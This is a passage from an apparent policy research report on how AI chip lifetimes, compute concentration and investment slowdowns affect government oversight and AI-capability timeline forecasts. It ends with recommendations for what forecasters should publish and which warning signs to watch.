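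It also matters why chips have short lives. Chips that owners replace early to free up power can still be useful elsewhere, but if customers no longer want the work that old chips do, even cheap second-hand ones are of little use.

### What it would mean for oversight

Governments would find a concentrated industry easier to supervise in some ways. A rule requiring owners to report their largest customers could cover 71% of the world's computing power by applying to only five companies. All five are American, so the United States would have much more influence over them than other governments would.

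Rules that track only ownership would have missed the Colossus 1 rental. Regulators who want to know which developer could train a very large model need to know who is renting each large cluster and when the contract ends.

Concentration would also give private owners power over the developers that depend on them. After the Colossus 1 deal, Musk reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" from any AI company whose systems harm humanity. Willison (2026) points out in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic. An owner could use such a right to stop a reckless developer faster than a court could, or to weaken a careful competitor.

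SpaceX can end the rentals by giving notice, without alleging any harm. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, finds that later terms let either side give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so the rentals could end in April and May. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term.

Replacing that capacity quickly would be hard. The SpaceX agreements would cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery, while *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's longer-term commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others at about $46 billion for the year to September 2027. Another $213.8 billion of planned spending depends on suppliers' financing, sites or approvals, or on cancellable contracts. A shake-out among those suppliers would therefore strengthen the position of the companies that already provide Anthropic's computing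 power.

The political risk goes beyond AI developers. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, compares the hyperscalers to the railway companies of America's Gilded Age and fears a similar corruption of democracy. Regulators might easily identify five very rich companies but struggle to control them.

If computing power spread more widely, the chips would be harder to find. Epoch AI bases its ownership estimates mainly on chip makers' sales disclosures, so the estimates would not show most later resales. They also leave out chips smuggled into China, and already attribute a significant minority of the world's computing power to unidentified owners. Every resale would make it harder for officials to enforce export rules.

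Small clusters of old chips would pose a narrower risk than the largest data centres. Their owners could run open-weight models for harmful purposes, or retrain them to remove safeguards, but could not train a frontier model. University researchers could use the same chips to test models without the developers' permission. A longer economic life would increase both the risk of misuse and the scope for independent research, and officials would have to track each chip through more owners.

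## How should forecasts used in AI safety take chip lifetimes into account?

A forecast of when AI will gain a dangerous ability will usually be wrong by weeks or months if it assumes the wrong chip lifetime, but it could be wrong by years if it misses a lasting slowdown in investment.

### Where computing power enters the forecasts

Many safety forecasts estimate when AI will be able to do most of the work of AI research, because progress could then speed up sharply. One example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. Its model, built by Thomas Kwa, depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that algorithms were improving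 fivefold a year in January 2026.

Kwa also tested which assumptions change the date most. The two with the largest effect were how quickly new algorithms become harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to take over the next part of the work. But Kwa used only one path for computing power, so the test can't show how a collapse in investment would affect the date.

Other forecasters estimate how many developers could build a model of a given size, which depends on the cost of computing power. On the assumptions used earlier for a university cluster, 1e26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros) would take about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. Renting them would cost about $207 million at the late November 2026 price and $119 million at the October 2025 price. If owners charged only enough to recover their costs, rental would cost about $215 million if chips lasted three years and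 $145 million if they lasted six. More companies could therefore afford such a model if chips lasted longer. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, they would cut the cost of a given capability by the same proportion, about a third, in about four months.

Some laws also set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 1e26. Chip lifetimes hardly affect whether a leading developer can cross these thresholds, because 32,500 H100s, enough to cross either one, are less than 0.2% of the computing power that the five leading developers probably use.

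Better algorithms weaken such rules much more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 1e26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. A rule based only on whether a model had passed 1e26 operations would miss these models.

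### Turning an error in computing power into months

Suppose a developer has less computing power than forecast, but its computing power still grows at the forecast rate. It then reaches every later level late, by the same amount of time:

delay in months = 12 × ln(factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the factor is the forecast divided by the true figure. If compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the recent pace at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a forecast is double the true figure, compute reaches the forecast level 12 × 0.69 ÷ 1.39, or six, months late. The table gives delays in months for several errors. In the last column, the error is the difference in compute stock between a three-year and a six-year chip life.

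| Yearly growth | Stock 6% smaller than forecast | Forecast 1.75 times too high | Forecast twice too high | Chips last three years, not six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 7 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 times | 1.8 | 17 | 21 | 8 |
| 1.3 times | 2.8 | 26 | 32 | 17 |

Chip lifetimes have little effect on forecast dates while computing power grows quickly. At the recent 2.5-fold growth in additions, assuming that chips last three years instead of six delays the forecast date by less than a month. At 1.5-fold growth, the delay is eight months. Slower growth lengthens the delay because retired chips make up a larger share of all chips ever sold and the industry takes longer to make up any given loss.

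The earlier estimate was that a given income can pay for 1.75 times as many chips if they last six years instead of three. The five-month delay based on this factor is close to an upper limit. Including running costs lowers the factor to about 1.5 and the delay to 3.5 months. The effect also applies only to buyers who would actually order fewer chips, and it builds up over several years of purchases.

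### When growth itself slows

The formula works only if growth continues at the same rate after the error. If growth slows, the delay widens every year:

delay = time to the milestone on the old trend × (ln(old growth) ÷ ln(new growth) − 1)

If growth in computing power slows from fourfold a year to twofold, any given increase takes twice as long. A milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year, and one that was five years away is delayed by five.

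METR researchers found the same contrast in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which forecasts when AI will complete month-long software tasks half the time. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and they call the length that an AI system completes half the time its time horizon. If every time horizon were half as long as measured, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later. If time horizons took twice as long to double, it would be 4.8 years later.

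A plausible slowdown in spending can delay AI capabilities by several years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's forecast of its own spending on computing power, which grows near its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. In the paper's model, AI becomes able to do month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The dates rest on data up to 2025, but even if they change, a slowdown delays more distant capabilities by more.

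In the earlier scenarios, additions of chips stay flat or halve from 2027. By the end of 2029, the five leading developers would be about 16 months behind the path without failures if additions stayed flat, and about 21 months behind if they halved. In both cases the delay would grow each year after that.

### How closely capabilities follow computing power

The calculations so far assume that capabilities depend only on computing power. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because developers use most of their research chips for experiments, many of which test new algorithms, and not for the final training runs of released models. A developer can therefore need an enormous stock of chips to design a model that takes only modest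 compute to train.

The delay depends heavily on whether algorithms would keep improving without more chips. The table assumes that algorithms have made computing power three times as productive every year, while computing power itself has grown fourfold.

| | Computing power suddenly halves, then grows as before | Growth in computing power falls from fourfold to twofold, milestone three years away |
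|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve at the same pace regardless | About 3 months' delay | About 1.2 years' delay |
| Algorithms improve only as fast as computing power allows | About 6 months' delay | 3 years' delay |

If computing power stood still for two years and then resumed its growth, it would end up 6.8 times smaller than in Kwa's forecast. This would set progress back by about nine months if algorithms went on improving fivefold a year, or by the full two years if they paused too.

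Whitfill and colleagues assume that progress in algorithms depends on computing power, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that ideas become harder to find over time. In their model, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on how fast experimental compute grows, so halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons. They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Within each family, time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they predicted, with some levelling off at the top. They do not regard this result as decisive, and it doesn't test whether finding better algorithms requires more compute, because the models in each family share the same algorithms.

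Some direct evidence suggests that better algorithms need larger machines. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. The Transformer reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 6 in very small training runs of 1e15 operations, 28 at 1e17, and an extrapolated 91 at the scale of the models that introduced it in 2017. Developers with only small machines would have gained much less from the Transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such algorithms weaken the case that AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months at close to their current scale.

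Gains from better data may depend less on chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026; Dwarkesh Patel, not Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis) trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs added a further gain of about 3.7 times. Together these amount to about 1.9-fold a year, slower than the threefold rate in the table. Frontier developers may have gained more, because the study's largest runs used only 1e19 operations and its tests were fairly easy. Companies can collect and filter text without a huge training cluster, although making new training data with AI also takes chips.

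The dispute over how much AI now speeds up its own development depends on the same question. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports an independent finding by METR that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive would also buy more chips to test their ideas. Its model makes software progress proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so halving research compute slows software progress by about 27%.

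That figure would probably rise as AI systems do more of the research, since they need chips for their own work as well as for the experiments. A loss of computing power would then reduce both the AI systems' work and the experiments. The lower row of the table is therefore likely to become the better guide over time, unless AI finds ways to improve algorithms with few experiments.

Progress can also speed up with no matching change in the number of chips. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Epoch AI had expected OpenAI's computing power to grow in 2026 about as fast as before, so a forecast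 based on chip counts alone would have missed the acceleration.

Pretraining loss is also an imperfect guide. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of capability did not speed up by the same amount. It cites Kaplan's example of three versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains came from reinforcement learning, which also uses chips.

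### What a crash would do to warnings and policy

In 2024, Todd pointed out in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* that Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than half in 2018, 2020 and 2022, so another such fall was quite likely. AI development continued after all three falls, which suggests that a fall in share prices alone should barely change the dates in a forecast. A fall in chip orders should change them much more, though Todd expects the effect to take a couple of years to appear.

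Todd worried more about the consequences for safety work. Many of its donors hold wealth that rises and falls with AI shares, so a crash could halve the money behind the field just as it needed to plan for longer timelines. He expected a smaller funding squeeze than in 2023, after the collapse in cryptocurrencies, but advised organisations to prepare for it. He also thought people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and that passing laws would be harder for some years because the issue would feel less urgent. He added that this reaction might not be rational.

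Some campaigners for stricter rules expect the opposite. They argue that a crash would leave AI companies with less money, less support in the press and less political influence, giving their critics the best chance to win enforceable limits. Both effects could happen, one after the other. Companies would lobby less effectively in the first months, while the loss of public urgency might last for years. A government would probably miss the opening created by weaker lobbying unless it had drafted a bill before the crash.

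Safety writers also disagree about what to conclude about AI from a crash. Some sceptics would take it as proof that powerful AI is far off. Others reply that investors can withdraw for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as interest rates or one company's bad debts. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, argues that "There can be a bubble on top of a very real phenomenon" and that talk of a bubble can itself reduce political support and then spending. He urges people who work on AI policy to make contingency plans.

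How far forecasters push back their dates should depend on the cause of the crash. If lenders withdrew while customers still rented every available chip, as happened in much of 2026, the crash would show that money was scarce but would show little about what AI can do. Forecasters would then push dates back only because future models would have fewer chips. If customers stopped renting chips because AI had not proved useful enough, forecasters should push dates back further, because that would also be evidence that capabilities were weaker than they had thought.

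The public may not make this distinction, so researchers have good reason to publish conditional forecasts before a crash. A researcher might forecast that a capability will arrive by 2031 if spending keeps growing and by 2034 if it goes flat. After a crash, they can then point to the second date instead of having to explain a revised forecast to an audience that already suspects a false alarm.

### What forecasters should publish

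Forecasters should give at least three paths for investment, such as continued growth, flat spending and a sharp fall, with a probability for each. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI 2030* found that the growth in computing power could continue to 2030, but listed changes in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not. A single compute path, even an average of the three, would not show how much computing power could vary with investment.

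Forecasters should also state how they treat retired chips. If additions are at least doubling each year, they can leave retirements out, because assuming a three-year rather than a six-year life moves dates by two months at most. Below about 1.5-fold growth, they should subtract retired chips and state the average life and spread of lives they assume. They should state the installation delay too, since it still causes larger errors than retirement does.

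Forecasts should also vary chip life with investment, because owners would probably keep old chips longer in a slump. A forecast that halves purchases and assumes a three-year life therefore exaggerates the fall in computing power, unless demand has also collapsed.

Finally, forecasters should say whether they assume that algorithmic progress depends on computing power, and ideally show results under both assumptions. The choice barely changes the forecast dates in a boom, but it can more than double the delay in a slump.

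Modelling choices unrelated to chips can affect forecasts more than assumptions about chip lifetimes do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. According to Kwa, changing the newer model's assumption about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Better data on chip lifetimes would not narrow that range.

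### Warning signs

Forecasters can watch four public signs that the industry is moving from one investment path to another. The table gives rough thresholds for these signs, derived from the earlier examples.

| Sign | Reading that should prompt a change | Likely time until frontier developers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rents | H100s below about $1.90 an hour while the newest chips also get cheaper | Two quarters or more, as weak owners stop buying |
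| Loan terms | Lenders refuse loans longer than a year, or want chips paid off within three | One to two years, through sites that nobody builds |
| Write-downs | Owners book large losses on AI chips less than three years old | Little direct effect, but evidence of short economic lives |
| Chip orders | Yearly growth in additions below 1.5-fold for several quarters | Two to four quarters |

The rent threshold is about what the neocloud in the earlier example needed to meet its loan payments. Rents change the fastest of the four signs, but they are hard to interpret alone. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that we would expect the price of computing power to rise if algorithms were improving quickly compared with the supply of chips, because each chip could then do more valuable work. Rising rents can accompany either faster progress or a credit squeeze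 that limits new supply. Loan terms help distinguish them, since lenders should be eager to lend in the first case and reluctant in the second.

Write-downs come late and can miss losses on individual chips, so a year without them is weak evidence that chips are keeping their value. Early retirements, such as those Amazon disclosed, are more informative. Chip orders are most closely tied to future computing power, but forecasters who estimate them from capex need to remove the effect of accounting changes like Microsoft's new schedule for buildings.

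None of these signs shows how developers divide their chips among different uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee their AI agents. Anthropic has released a first set of its own figures and plans to let outside evaluators check them. If OpenAI and Google did the same, forecasters could see whether a developer in a slump was cutting research or service to users. A cut to research would delay new capabilities much more.
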